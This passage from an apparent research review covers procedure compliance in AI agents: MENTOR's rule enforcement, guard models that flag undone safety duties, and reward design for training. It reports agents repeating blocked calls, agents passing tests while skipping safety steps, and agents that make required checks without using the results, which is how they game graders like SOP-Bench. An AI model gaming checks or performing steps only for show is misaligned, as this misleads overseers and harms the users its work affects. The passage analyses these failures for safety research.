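MENTOR's advantage over systems that only block calls seems to come partly from its guidance. On a task where the agent should have booked economy, the rule-based system AgentSpec stopped the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and 5 runs ended without a flight. In the operations domain, however, Qwen3.6 did better with AgentSpec, succeeding in 84% of single runs compared with 79% with MENTOR.

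Weak agents may ignore the advice. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check a hospital's food supplies before giving a patient milk. MENTOR blocked the milk and suggested the check, but the agent tried other actions, repeated the blocked call, and ended the run with the patient untreated. Another version of MENTOR intervenes while the model is writing, setting the probability of forbidden tool names to zero and raising the probability of useful ones. With this version, Llama checked the supplies and treated the patient. This method requires access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

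### Wrong translations and wrong labels

Language models wrote both the rules and the test traces and may have misread the manual in the same way, so agreement between the two does not prove that the translation is correct. In the operations domain, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on 34% with rules written by Claude Sonnet. In retail, Sonnet's rules did slightly better than Opus's.

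MENTOR also needs a language model during the run to turn requests and free-text tool results into labels that the rules can use. For example, if the distance tool replies in a sentence, this model has to decide whether the trip is under 500 km. Labeling mistakes can make an agent perform worse than it would without MENTOR. In the game hospital, Qwen3 solved 80% of tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but only 2% when Qwen3.6 did. Without MENTOR, Qwen3 solved about a third of the tasks in all five runs, which is a stricter test than three runs.

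A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model labelled nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini in that domain, so good labels do not have to come from a large model.

GPT-4.1's labels cost 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task. The translation is a one-time expense, for which the researchers used a $100-a-month Claude subscription. They call the added time negligible, which is fair for the version that sends written advice to most agents, but the version that changes word probabilities can make runs much longer. In the airline domain, Qwen3 proposed an average of 3.1 calls per task without MENTOR, 4.2 with written advice and 14.2 with changed probabilities.

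### Duties that no manual lists

MENTOR can track a duty only if the manual states it. Programmers often have duties that depend on what they have just done, such as deleting a temporary file that contains customer data. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether guard models, which monitor an agent's behaviour for safety problems, can detect when the agent fails to carry out such a duty.

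GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed solutions by the model GLM-5.3 that had passed a coding benchmark's functional tests. It judged that 57% left out a required safety step and 30% included a forbidden action. One solution by another model added a "remember me" option to a website but never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could still work after it should have ended.

For their own benchmark, the researchers collected 120 runs with at least one undone duty and 120 with none, and two software engineers reviewed the labels. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the undone duties. In the runs with undone duties, no existing model listed exactly the right ones more than 10% of the time.

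Duties were harder to find when the agent had done more work since they arose. Five of the stronger models found an average of 43% of duties when at most four actions followed the earliest one, and 25% when more than sixteen did. The average also fell from 58% in runs with one undone duty to 24% in runs with five.

Feng and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 40,000 artificial runs. The model found 58% of the duties and gave exactly the right list in 22% of the runs that had any. It wrongly reported a duty in about 11% of the runs with nothing left to do.

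To test whether this helped, they let an agent work on 186 coding tasks and gave it the guard's list once, when it first tried to stop.

| Message when the agent tries to stop | Solutions that work | Solutions that work and are safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| General reminder to recheck safety | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| List from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| List from the trained guard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

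Sixteen of the 39 working but unsafe solutions became safe with the trained guard's list, while three others stopped working and one safe solution became unsafe. The trained guard beat Claude by five tasks, which could be chance. The comparison with the general reminder is stronger evidence that naming the missing step matters. The agent still failed to produce a safe, working solution for about 85% of the tasks.

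### How much credit does a silent step receive?

Delivering procedures to an agent and enforcing them both add work to every run. Training could instead produce an agent that follows procedures unaided, but only if the reward gives it a reason to take steps that seldom change the result.

With outcome-only reward, the agent receives one score for the final result. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. In its simplest form, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus that average.

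Turn-level credit is divided among the agent's turns, each made up of a message and any tool result that follows. One method, as in RUDDER's return redistribution, credits each turn with the change in the estimated chance of success.

A process reward scores the steps themselves. If a person or a program cannot score them directly, a process reward model can learn to do so from labelled examples.

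Suppose an agent attempts the same refund four times. It looks up the order every time but checks the customer's identity only twice. If it makes the check, it acts on the result, and otherwise it pays. An attempt scores 1 for a correct result if it pays an honest customer or refuses an impostor. The process reward gives 1 point for each required step and compares it with the average for that step across the four attempts. The table shows the credit in an attempt that includes the check.

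| Method | Order lookup, honest customer | Identity check, honest customer | Order lookup, impostor | Identity check, impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Turn-level credit from outcomes | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Process reward for each required step | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

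When the customer is an impostor, outcome-only reward gives the lookup as much credit as the check, even though every attempt included the lookup. Turn-level credit gives the whole 0.5 to the check. But if the customer is honest, all four attempts succeed, so only the process reward gives the check any credit.

A process reward model can learn that the check is required if its labels come from people who know the refund rules. If the labels are instead estimates of how often a run succeeds after each step, doing the check scores no better than skipping it when the customer is honest, and the process reward has the same gap as turn-level credit.

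### Training on compliance

Elkoussy and Perez used AgentLTL's compliance score as half of the training reward. A quarter was for the correct answer and a quarter for similarity to a reference trace. The compliance score is a process reward in that it measures the steps taken during a run, but GRPO received only the total reward for each run. Completing another required step therefore raised the run's score, and GRPO credited every action in the run for the increase.

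They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 short tasks with 16 attempts at each.

| Test | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two workflow patterns left out of training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark, with longer tasks | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the model did not raise its score by making more calls. It also improved when the tools had new names, which suggests that it learned more than the names. It still answered none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branches.

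The training took about 317 hours on one machine. The trained model runs without a checker, but training a much larger model would cost more, and this experiment gives no evidence that the method works at that scale. The main comparison is with the untrained model. An agent trained on correct answers alone would be a better baseline, because correct answers were part of the reward and might account for some of the improvement.

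### Learning to use a step, or only to show it

An agent rewarded for making a check may learn to make it and ignore the result. Suppose half the reward is for making the identity check and half is for the correct outcome, and one customer in ten is an impostor. An agent that never checks and always pays averages 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. One that checks but still always pays averages 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and one that acts on the result gets 1. Training therefore rewards the agent strongly for checking but adds only 0.05 for using the result. If half the customers in training are impostors, the agent that ignores the result averages 0.75, so using it adds 0.25.

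The AgentLTL experiment offers some evidence that agents use what their tools return. An agent could keep most of its compliance score by calling the right tools in the right order with wrong values, because the rules about exact arguments carry little weight. But the answers depended on the tool results, and accuracy rose along with compliance, so the trained model must often have used them. However, skipping one of these steps usually spoils the answer, so they resemble the key more than the identity check. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would also learn to use a check that seldom changes the outcome.

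SOP-Bench shows that a grader can pass an agent that looks up required information but doesn't use it. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent has to look up details such as the patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. Anand and colleagues found that this tool returns the correct answer whatever the agent enters, and that the benchmark never checks the inputs. In 68% of the Qwen3 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the inputs to a registration did not match the lookups. Using this score as a reward would teach an agent to make the calls without using what they return.

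The stepwise trial included the same domain, and its measure of compliance also ignores arguments, so some of its grounded answers may have the same fault. MENTOR's rules compare the registration with the earlier lookups and block the registration if the statuses differ. When agents were given MENTOR's written advice, none of the successful runs contained a mismatch. A training reward could make the same comparison and give credit for a lookup only when the agent passes on the result.
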